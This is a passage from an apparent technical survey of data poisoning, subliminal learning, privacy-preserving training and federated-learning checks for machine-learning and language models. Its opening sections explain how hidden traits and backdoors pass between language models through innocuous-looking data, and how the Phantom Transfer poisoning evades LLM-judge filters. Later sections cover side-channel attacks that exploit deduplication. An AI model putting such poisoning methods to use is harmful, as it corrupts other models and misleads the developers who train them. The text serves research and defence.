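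No content filter can detect anything about cats in a list such as "412, 533, 654". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports later findings by others that capabilities and backdoors can also pass from model to model in this way.

At first, the effect seemed to require a teacher and student that started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the models started from different parameters, and they explained this with a mathematical argument. If two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs tends to move all its parameters in the other's direction, including those that have nothing to do with numbers.

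Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer, though it was much weaker. They trained thousands of small students and compared each one's preference for the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and how much the animal's probability typically rose in those students.

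| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but an attacker who lacks one gets little from lists of numbers.

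The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. They found that the trait passed on only when this set was neither too small nor too large, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student chose "wolf" 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 9%. Tang and colleagues, however, saw the trait pass on when they trained all the parameters of a small model with 160 million parameters.

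Researchers also disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it, which would give developers a simple defence. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept the original frequencies, the small Pythia models retained 40% to 92% of the effect, while OLMo models retained only 5% to 36%. Shuffling also keeps those frequencies, so developers could not rely on it for the Pythia models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the model's internal activity and finds that removing this direction from the training data prevents the transfer, though a developer would first have to know which direction to remove.

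Some forms of training involve no teacher-written text to inspect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model score a student's own answers and trained the student to earn high scores. A hidden trait of the judge could still reach the student through the scores. Testing the finished model for the trait may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can also become stronger. For example, a developer who tests only for a preference for emerald could miss a change in the model's preference for a similar colour.

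### Poison that survives filtering

An outside attacker could hardly persuade a developer to train on lists of numbers. *Phantom Transfer* adapts the idea to ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers told a teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target. They then had GPT-5.1-mini rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer with even one rating that showed the slightest favour towards the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary."

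Models trained on these answers still came to favour the target, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, trained on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher, named the target when asked about its favourites. For comparison, the second column gives the rate after removing 10% of the records at random.

| Target | Random removal | Judge that knows the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Share of poison the judge found |
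|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 1.4% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 5.8% |

The judge found less than 6% of the poisoned records, even though it knew the target and the method. That is no better than its 7.8% false-alarm rate on clean data in the basic version. Paraphrasing worked better, but stopped only the attack for Stalin. Spectral signatures had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 Mini, which named Reagan 78% of the time with or without them.

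The researchers even trained a classifier on real examples of the poison. It sorted records into five groups, one clean and one for each target, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every record it flagged as poisoned eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%.

The classifier's low score suggests why filtering record by record fails. Suppose some harmless phrase appears in 5% of clean answers and 5.5% of poisoned ones. A judge can infer almost nothing from one answer with the phrase. Across 50,000 poisoned answers, though, the phrase appears about 2,750 times instead of 2,500, a difference of five standard deviations, and a model can learn from many such small differences at once during training. A developer with a clean version of the same dataset could notice that something was wrong but couldn't tell which answers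 to delete. *Phantom Transfer* does not identify the actual signals. It suggests that models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining, which would explain why the preference passes between model families.

The attack is seriously limited because its success depends on the share of records that are poisoned, as the first section explained. The researchers poisoned every record in the main experiments. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 records worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, both 40%. A version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned records out of 50,000. Few outsiders could control so much of a developer's data by leaving comments on websites, but someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could, and so could the maker of a model that developers use to generate one. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the poisoned answers, but they did not test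 whether human reviewers would.

### Honest records that filters remove

Because poisoned records are rare, a filter that catches all of them can still remove far more harmless records than poisoned ones. Suppose that 250 of a million records are poisoned, and that a judge flags all of them but also flags 7.8% of the harmless records. The filter would remove about 78,000 harmless records along with the 250, so 99.7% of what it removed would be harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, it would remove only about 700 harmless records, but the judge that achieved this rate had been told exactly what to look for.

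Some filters remove honest records by design. Spectral signatures do not identify which label the attacker chose, so Tran and colleagues remove the highest-scoring records from every label. From each, they take 1.5 times the expected number of planted records. For 250 planted pictures in CIFAR-10, they remove 375 pictures from each of ten labels, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 pictures are honest. The strongest-feature method removes 5,000 of 50,000 records when as few as 750 are planted. With this method, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

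In Koh and colleagues' attack on the Enron emails, the attacker adds 124 emails to the original 4,137, an increase of 3%. The filter then removes 5% of the total, or about 213 emails. If all the planted emails pass, the developer loses 213 honest ones. An attacker might even get the filter to remove the most useful emails, a possibility that Koh and colleagues mention but did not test.

An outlier filter removes the records that differ most from the average, including unusual but correct ones. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more picture quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. By their definition, the breed is a strong feature, so a filter that removes strong features may remove it. They also note that many features a model needs to do well on new data appear in only a few records. Overall accuracy can hide this damage, since a test set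 of 10,000 pictures may contain only three of the breed.

Something similar can happen with the way people write. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge screening for hidden affection for the United Kingdom removed answers including "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a shopping list with "bin liners". A teacher model had written these, but millions of British people write the same way. On a clean dataset, the same judge would remove some of their ordinary writing and keep the American equivalents.

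## Can privacy and validation be combined?

A developer could filter a dataset for planted records and then train on the rest with differential privacy. The two protections are closely related in theory, because both depend on how much a few records can change a result. But an ordinary filter can invalidate the privacy proof, and privacy rules can prevent the developer from inspecting the data.

### From a robust answer to a private one

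Statisticians call an estimate robust if it stays close to the truth even when somebody replaces some of the records with arbitrary values. The median, the middle value of a sorted list, is robust. Take seven numbers between 0 and 10:

1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9

The median is 5. Replacing the 9 with a 0 lowers it to 4, and no single replacement can move it below 4 or above 6.

To make the median private, the software gives every possible answer a score, which is the smallest number of records that would have to change to make that answer the median. For 8 to be the median, for example, at least four of the seven numbers must be 8 or more. Two already are, so the score is 2. The software then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score/2). With ε = 2, the probabilities are:

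| Answer | Score | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 43% |
| 4, 6 | 1 | 15.8% |
| 3, 7, 8 | 2 | 5.8% |
| 1, 2, 9 | 3 | 2.1% |
| 0, 10 | 4 | 0.8% |

This procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. Changing one record changes each score by at most one, and so changes each answer's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The software divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which also changes by at most that factor, so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. For instance, when the 9 becomes a 0, the probability of answering 5 falls from 43% to 15.8%, a factor of 2.7. The limit for ε = 2 is 7.4.

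With only seven records, the answer is wrong more than half the time, so it is not much use. If each number appeared 1,001 times, moving the median to 4 or 6 would take 501 changes. Even at ε = 0.1, the chance of any answer other than 5 would then be less than one in 30 billion.

The method would fail if it used the average instead of the median. If records could take any value, changing one could produce any average, so every possible answer would have a score of at most one and the software's choice would barely depend on the data.

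*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently showed that this recipe turns any robust estimator into a private one. In the version by Hopkins and colleagues, an answer's score is the number of records that would have to change to bring the robust estimate within a small distance of it. An answer with a low score must be close to the truth, because a few changes cannot move a robust estimate far. Distant answers have high scores and therefore tiny weights, but there may be a great many of them, especially when the developer estimates many quantities at once. The dataset has to be large enough to keep their combined weight small.

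For the averages of d normally distributed quantities, each with variance 1, the number of records needed is roughly

d/α² + d/(αε) + d × ln R/ε

where α is the permitted error and R is a limit, known in advance, on how large the averages can be. The first term is what accuracy requires without privacy. Ignoring constant factors, 100 averages with an error of 0.1 and R = 1,000 need about 10,000 records. Privacy at ε = 1 adds about 1,700, and privacy at ε = 0.01 adds 169,000.

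These results concern statistical estimates such as averages and regression lines, not the training of neural networks. Calculating the scores is also usually impractical because it requires searching through all the ways the dataset could change. Hopkins and colleagues found reasonably fast algorithms for some special cases, including the averages and covariances of normally distributed data. These algorithms also tolerate corrupted records.

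### From private to robust

The reverse direction, from privacy to robustness, follows from group privacy. Suppose that an estimator is ε-private and that its error exceeds α with probability β. Asi and colleagues show that after k records change, that probability is at most e^(kε) × β. If ε is 0.1 and β is one in a million, changing fifty records raises the chance of a large error to at most 0.015%, and changing a hundred raises it to at most 2.2%. At 139 records the bound exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. A private estimator that almost never fails on clean data can therefore withstand many more planted records than one that fails 1% of the time.

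Asi and colleagues prove that privacy and robustness to corrupted records are nearly equivalent for problems with only a few unknown quantities. The smallest error possible under ε-differential privacy is within a constant factor of the smallest error possible when an attacker can corrupt (ln n)/ε of the n records. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, the attacker can corrupt about 92 records, or 0.9%.

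Privacy must hold for every possible dataset, while a robust estimator only has to work when the honest records come from a well-behaved distribution. But robust estimators often tolerate a fixed share of bad records, while private ones usually tolerate only a small number. Researchers continue to use the link between privacy and robustness in both directions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) builds private estimators from robust ones, and uses the reverse link, from private to robust, to prove limits on what fast private algorithms can do.

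### Testing a dataset privately

A developer can also test whether a dataset is stable before computing anything from it. The test must itself be private, because a simple "pass" or "fail" could depend on one person's record. Dwork and Lei introduced such a test in 2009, according to *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021), and called it propose-test-release. In the version that *Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) describes, the developer:

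1. proposes a limit on how far one record can move the result;
2. counts how many records would have to change before the dataset broke that limit, and adds random noise to the count;
3. releases the result with noise scaled to the proposed limit if the noisy count is high enough, and otherwise uses much more noise.

Some versions refuse to answer when the test fails.

Changing one record can move the median of numbers between 0 and 10 by as much as 10. In the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, for example, changing one 0 to a 10 moves the median from 0 to 10, so noise that covers every possible list would have to be scaled to 10. In the earlier list of seven numbers, changing one record can move the median by at most 1, so the developer might propose a limit of 1.

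That list only just meets the limit. Replacing the 5 with a 4 gives 1, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 9, where one more change can move the median from 4 to 6, so the count is 1. If each number appears 1,001 times, somebody would have to replace every 5 to break the limit, so the count is 1,001. Changing one record changes the count by at most one, and a little noise hides that. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noisy count has to exceed about 12. The long list passes and the short one almost certainly fails. The δ covers the rare case where the noise lets an unstable dataset through.

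Propose-test-release checks only for stability, so a long list of false numbers that agree with one another would easily pass. It is also less accurate than the scoring method. Asi and colleagues report that using it to make a robust estimator private gives an error about 1/ε times as large, or ten times at ε = 0.1. Variants are still in use. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (2025) privately checks that a sample is "good enough" before applying a method that is private only on good samples.

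### How a filter breaks the proof

Most developers filter their data without privacy precautions. DP-SGD's guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one record when training starts. If a filter runs first, one record in the collected data may affect whether many others are kept for training, so the same guarantee may not hold for the collected data.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can exploit deduplication in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a photograph of Alice is in a training set, and the developer deletes every copy of any picture that occurs more than once. The attacker contributes a copy of the photograph labelled "truck". If the photograph is already in the set, the filter deletes both copies. If it isn't, the attacker's copy stays and the model learns to call the picture a truck.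 The attacker can then find out which happened by showing the trained model the photograph.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. The table shows how often each attack identified a training picture at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

| What the filter does | Attack | Planted pictures per target | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Best earlier attack | 8 | 6.3% |
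| Deletes all copies | New attack | 1 | 98.0% |
| Keeps one of several exact copies | New attack | 1 | 40.9% |
| Keeps one of several near-copies | New attack | 8 | 90.4% |

In the third row, the filter keeps the attacker's copy half the time, which makes the attack less reliable. The attack in the last row avoids this by planting eight pictures similar to the target. The filter scores how similar two pictures are and treats a score of 0.9 or more as a match. Each planted picture scores 0.9 against the target but only about 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) against the others. The filter therefore finds no matches and keeps all eight if the target is absent, but keeps only one of the nine pictures if it is present.

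Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 such pictures around one target, removed near-copies, and trained on the rest with DP-SGD. Adding or removing the target then changed about 256 training records instead of one. When the accounting method gave ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the attack showed that the true values for filtering and training together were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The privacy proof for DP-SGD was correct, but it applied to the filtered data, not to the data people had contributed.

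Defences against poisoning can leak in the same way. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, gives less weight to users whose updates resemble each other, because they may be one attacker with several accounts. An attacker can test whether a certain person is taking part by sending updates similar to that person's and checking whether the model learns from them. This worked 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't exploit FoolsGold, though the experiment had only five ordinary users.

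Filters on a model's output can be even worse for privacy. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter that blocks any output matching the training data, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to its blocklist. They recovered about 90% of the keys by checking which continuations the filter blocked, although the model had never trained on them. Private training would not have helped, because the keys leaked from the blocklist.

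### Repairing the guarantee

A filter leaves the privacy guarantee intact if it judges each record separately, by a rule fixed without looking at the private data. Two collections that differ in one record then still differ in at most one record after filtering. Comparing a file with a published hash meets this condition, and so does rejecting a row with a negative age. Deduplication and outlier filters don't meet it, because they compare records with each other. Neither does the language-model judge in *Phantom Transfer* that first read 1,000 records to list suspicious themes. A drift check can also fail the condition if it discards whole batches, because one extra record could push a batch over the limit and cause 100,000 others to be removed.

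For filters that compare records, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend a privacy proof that covers both the filter and the training. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) considers several ways to get one. Group privacy always applies, but the group may be the entire dataset. A developer can set the filter's rules using public data, if good public data exists. The developer can also make the filter itself private, but the added noise can reduce accuracy more than the private training does, and a new private algorithm is another place to make mistakes.

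Hu and colleagues prefer to keep the ordinary filter and calculate how much it weakens the privacy guarantee. For deduplication, this depends on the size of the largest cluster of near-copies. If no cluster has more than ten records, replacing one record can affect up to twenty others. By their formula, ε then rises from 1 to 21 under the Laplace mechanism, a standard way of adding noise. If the software replaces the records in each cluster with their average instead of deleting them, ε rises only to 1.2, provided that every near-copy is within 0.01 of its cluster's centre and no record has a norm above 1. But averaging can leave ten nearly identical records in the training set, and models tend to memorise repeated records. They give no corresponding figure for DP-SGD with random batches, the usual method for neural networks.

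Their calculation also gives no useful result for a dataset in which adding one record would make the filter delete almost everything else. They suggest using propose-test-release to refuse such datasets, and work out the details for a method of compressing data. A similar test for deduplication should refuse the dataset with 256 planted pictures, because it is one record away from forming a huge cluster. An attacker could use such refusals to block training, but would not learn whether the target was in the dataset.

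Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to deduplicate. Their attack requires planting records made for one particular target, while repeated records can leak even when no attacker has planted anything.

Sometimes a private filter is clearly worth building. A hospital with a few hundred scans might use them only to pick similar pictures from a huge public collection, then train on the public pictures alone. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Curation Leaks* (2026) that the choice of public pictures can still reveal which private ones guided it. One common method scores each public picture by its similarity to the closest private picture. An attacker can add a picture resembling a suspected private one to the public collection, with an odd caption such as "ratatouille", and later check whether the model has learned that association. With 100 private satellite images, this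 identified up to 21.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the filter selected the planted picture, rather than training a new model for every test. They had confirmed separately that five such pictures among a million left a detectable trace.

Adding noise to the similarity scores largely stopped the leak. In a test with 1,000 private pictures, the true-positive rate fell from 98.4% to 5.4% at ε = 100 and to 1.1% at ε = 10, compared with 1% for guessing. Wahdany and colleagues do not establish how much worse the noise makes the selected pictures.

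### Checking contributions that nobody may open

In federated learning, each user's phone sends the developer an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters, and the developer never receives the user's records. According to Xie and colleagues, Google's keyboard Gboard and Apple's Siri have used a differentially private version. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This prevents the server from checking for suspicious updates or clipping those that are too large.

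Clipping an update on the user's phone is enough to protect that user, because the privacy guarantee for one user depends only on the size of that user's contribution and the noise in the sum. But a malicious phone can skip the clipping and send an update a thousand times too large. *RoFL* (2021) therefore requires each phone to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

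*Armadillo* (2025) builds such a proof from an old theorem that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. Suppose that the limit on the norm is 10 and the update is (3, 4, 5). The squares add up to 50, which is 50 less than 10². The phone finds four squares that make up the difference, such as 7² + 1² + 0² + 0², and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy

3² + 4² + 5² + 7² + 1² + 0² + 0² = 10²

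For the update (9, 9), the squares add up to 162, so the phone would need four squares that add up to −62, which is impossible because squares can't add up to a negative number. But the encryption uses arithmetic that returns to zero after some very large number, like a clock, so a cheat could look for enormous entries that wrap round to the right total. A second, rougher proof rules this out by showing that every entry is too small to do so.

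A limit on the size of each update stops one phone from dominating the sum, but it doesn't stop many phones from doing so together. Suppose 1,000 phones each send an update of norm 1, and 50 of them are malicious. If the 950 honest updates point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about 31. The 50 malicious updates can all point the same way, so their sum can have a norm of 50. Honest updates usually agree to some extent, which helps the defender, but the proof doesn't prevent collusion. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires signed contributions and suggests a type of signature that reveals when one participant submits twice without revealing who it is. An attacker who can register 50 participants could still get around this.

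*SLVR* (2025) performs more informative checks on the hidden updates. The participants jointly compute the median norm and reject any update larger than a chosen multiple of it. If five updates have norms of 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 40 and the multiple is 2, the limit is 2.2. The participants also test each user's model on other users' private data and compare its accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This can expose a useless or destructive update, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact would probably pass. The test could also penalise an honest user whose data is unlike everyone else's.

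Another robust method, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), the trimmed mean can tolerate up to half of the users being malicious, but encryption makes such methods harder to apply because it hides the values they need to compare.

### Looking for faults in synthetic samples

None of these checks shows a developer what the data looks like, and people find many faults by looking. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues (2019) used federated learning with differential privacy to train models that generate artificial text and pictures resembling the data on users' devices. Developers can inspect these samples freely, and the researchers found that they reveal many common data faults. Suppose an app update starts turning photographs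 upside down on a tenth of all phones. A model trained on data from the phones should produce some upside-down pictures, so the developer can find the fault without opening anyone's photographs.

The same method is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that a few users planted, because differential privacy limits those users' effect on the samples. With ε = 0.1 for each user and a negligible δ, three malicious phones can raise the probability of a sample that shows their trigger by a factor of at most 1.35.

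## What does differential privacy cost, and is it applied as proved?

Noise that hides the influence of three malicious phones also hides some of what the model could learn from honest users. Adding it lowers the model's accuracy and raises the developer's computing costs. The guarantee holds only if the software does exactly what the proof assumes.

### VaultGemma's test scores

Google compared VaultGemma, its privately trained model, with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The *VaultGemma* report gives these scores, in percent:

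| Test | Task | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose how a passage continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Choose how to do an everyday task | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

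HellaSwag offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. VaultGemma scores 14 points above that, and Gemma 3 scores 36 points above it. The largest gap between the two models is on TriviaQA. This fits the purpose of differential privacy, since many TriviaQA answers depend on facts that few documents mention.

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is too favorable on HellaSwag and PIQA, where GPT-2 does better. The comparison with Gemma 3, however, probably overstates the accuracy lost to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. In exchange for lower accuracy, VaultGemma provides a privacy guarantee for each sequence. In the test by Diwan and colleagues, it also copied often-repeated passages word for word about 30% less than Gemma 2 did.

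### Why the batches are so large

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and the amount does not depend on the batch size. VaultGemma had about a billion parameters and a noise multiplier of 0.614, so the noise at each step had a total length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,400, times the clipping norm.

The gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences can add up to at most 1,000 clipping norms, even if they all point the same way, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as their sum. Google used batches averaging 517,989 sequences, whose gradients can add up to at most 27 times the length of the noise. In practice, gradients point in partly different directions, so their sum is much shorter than this maximum. Training can still work when the noise is longer than the sum, because the noise takes a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the sum of the gradients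 points in a similar direction from step to step.

Google ran 100,000 such steps on 2,048 of its own chips. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the 13-trillion-token dataset. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter. The usual recommendation for ordinary training is about 20, though many developers use far more.

The same calculation explains why larger models are harder to train privately. If a model has 100 times as many parameters, the noise vector is ten times as long, but clipping still limits the gradients to the same length.

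### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into training it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of a privately trained model depends largely on the number of parameters, the number of training steps, and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma this ratio is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 millionths.

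They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise. From the results they built a function that estimates the loss for any combination in between. A developer can then plan a training run as follows:

1. Fix ε, the number of records and the amount of computation.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use exactly that much computation.
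3. Use privacy accounting to find the noise that each combination requires.
4. Look up the predicted loss for each and choose the lowest.

The best private models are small. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. McKenna and colleagues tested a configuration close to the optimum under ordinary scaling laws, and it did very badly at most privacy levels.

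More computation eventually stops reducing the loss. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss reaches its minimum at around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Beyond a certain batch size, each record enters so many batches that the noise has to grow as fast as the batch, so the noise-batch ratio stops falling. Only more data or a larger ε can then lower the ratio. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10.

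Increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns beyond roughly N√(ε/T), for N records and T steps. For VaultGemma, that is about 57 million sequences, over a hundred times the batch size Google used. Google was therefore limited by computation, and larger batches would still have helped.

Training with differential privacy differs from ordinary training even when the guarantee is very weak. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still looked more like the ratio for ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training.

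McKenna and colleagues used batches of 1,024 throughout and assumed that larger batches would matter only by changing the noise-batch ratio. VaultGemma was a good test of this assumption, because its batches were about 500 times as large. With a modified version of the method, Google predicted the model's final loss to within 1%.

### Work since VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it believed the model was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. No larger one seems to have followed by December 2026.

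Some newer work reduces the computation needed to set up private training. Developers often find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but this fails with DP-SGD. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, explain that the noise grows relative to the gradients as layers get wider. For example, widening a square layer from 256 to 1,024 units doubles the ratio. Changing the step size scales noise and gradients equally, so it cannot correct this. Their method trains the small model with the same noise-to-gradient ratio in every layer that the large model will have. Step sizes chosen this way matched or beat individually tuned ones on several kinds of network, including GPT-2.

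Another method, *DP-OPD* (2026), trains a small model privately with guidance from a larger one that never changes. One earlier method trained both models privately and had to divide the privacy budget between them. Another trained only the larger model privately, then used it to generate artificial text for training the smaller one. The test of DP-OPD used a model with 82 million parameters, a tenth the size of VaultGemma.

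Theoretical results are more encouraging. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two idealised language tasks, (ε, δ)-privacy does not slow the rate at which errors shrink as data grows, provided δ is not too small. However, this rate gives little indication of how much data a real model needs.

### More false statements

Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automated checker found support for 37.7% of the model's claims after non-private fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. It found support for 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model may have learned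 nothing useful about these topics.

Human annotators found a larger difference. Among the articles that the checker rated more highly, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's claims at ε = 16. The problem did not show up in perplexity, because the private models often had lower perplexity on the real articles than the ordinary model did. In the test on AI topics, the checker found support for 43% of VaultGemma's claims and 51.9% of Gemma 3 1B's.

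A small experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests why private models invent things. They counted which word followed which in made-up statements about people, foods and places, then added noise to every count, including the zeros. Suppose the data mentions Ana three times, always with rice, and 24 other foods are possible. At ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 3. About half of the 24 zeros become positive, and together they total about 36, compared with 3.5 for rice. A model that uses these counts links Ana with rice about one time in eleven. The privately fine-tuned language models also spread probability over more words than the ordinary ones did.

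### Private fine-tuning and its critics

A developer can avoid much of this loss by taking a model trained without privacy and fine-tuning it with DP-SGD. The model has already learned the language, and methods such as LoRA train few parameters. The noise vector for a million parameters is about a thirtieth as long as the one for a billion. In the film-review experiment by Waheed and colleagues, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

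Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini criticise this approach in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2024). They argue that text on the public web can still be private, so calling a model "private" when it was first trained on web data without protection could mislead people and damage trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that good results on standard tests carry over to sensitive data such as medical records, which may look nothing like web data. The largest models are also too big to run on a user's own device, so people may have to send their data to another company to use them.

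The VaultGemma report makes the related objection that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised earlier, and that attackers can search all the parameters of an open model.

Some evidence weakens the doubt about sensitive data, at least for images. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) privately fine-tuned image classifiers and came within a few percentage points of the best non-private ones on four datasets, two of them medical. A developer can also make a narrower privacy claim. Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, accurately state that their method protects a specific fine-tuning dataset, but it does not protect the people in the pretraining data. Protecting them as well means starting from a model pretrained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, and accepting its lower scores.

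### Rare groups lose more accuracy

Differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy much more for some people than it does on average. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with few training records (*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, 2019). One DP-SGD model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than under ordinary training.

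Clipping and noise both contribute to the harm to small groups that the model fits badly. Suppose a batch has 990 records from a large group, with gradients of norm 0.8, and ten from a small group, with gradients of norm 5. If the gradients within each group point the same way, they sum to a norm of 792 for the large group and 50 for the small one, so the small group contributes 6% of the total. Clipping each gradient to a norm of 1 reduces the small group's sum to 10, or 1.2% of the total. With a noise multiplier of 4, the noise is then 40% as large as the small group's sum but only 0.5% as large as the large group's. Outlier filters harm the same small group by deleting its records.

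Later results are mixed. Farrand and colleagues (2020) found unequal losses even with slightly unbalanced data and weak privacy. But when de Oliveira and colleagues chose the best network design separately for private and ordinary training, differences between groups shrank or hardly changed more often than they grew (*An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*). Berrada and colleagues' private medical classifiers also showed no larger differences between demographic groups than ordinary ones. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on how well the developer sets up private training, though neither of the last two results rules it out for a very rare group.

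### Shuffled batches

The proof for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch at random, independently of the others. Most training software instead shuffles the records and cuts them into batches of equal size, which is simpler and faster. Developers have often trained with shuffled batches but reported the ε for independent sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) that this can understate the true ε substantially.

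When 10,000 records are shuffled and split into 100 batches of 100, every record lands in exactly one batch. If each batch instead includes each record independently with a 1% chance, a given record is left out of all 100 batches with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Even without any noise, an observer could then detect the record in at most 63% of training runs, because it had no effect on the others. With shuffling, the observer could detect it every time. After four passes, the chance that independent sampling never picks a given record falls to about 2%, but under shuffling the observer still knows exactly how often each record was used.

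Google first loaded VaultGemma's training data in uniform batches and then switched to independent sampling, according to its announcement of the model. Because Google's chips need batches of a fixed size, the software pads small batches with blanks and trims large ones, and the privacy accounting allows for the trimming. The hardware settings imply a fixed size of 524,288 sequences, which is nearly nine standard deviations above the average batch size, so the software would almost never have had to drop a sequence.

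### Estimating ε by attack

An audit tests a stated ε from outside. The auditor trains many models with a planted record and many without it, then tries to tell them apart. The limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference, turned round, gives

ε ≥ ln [(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

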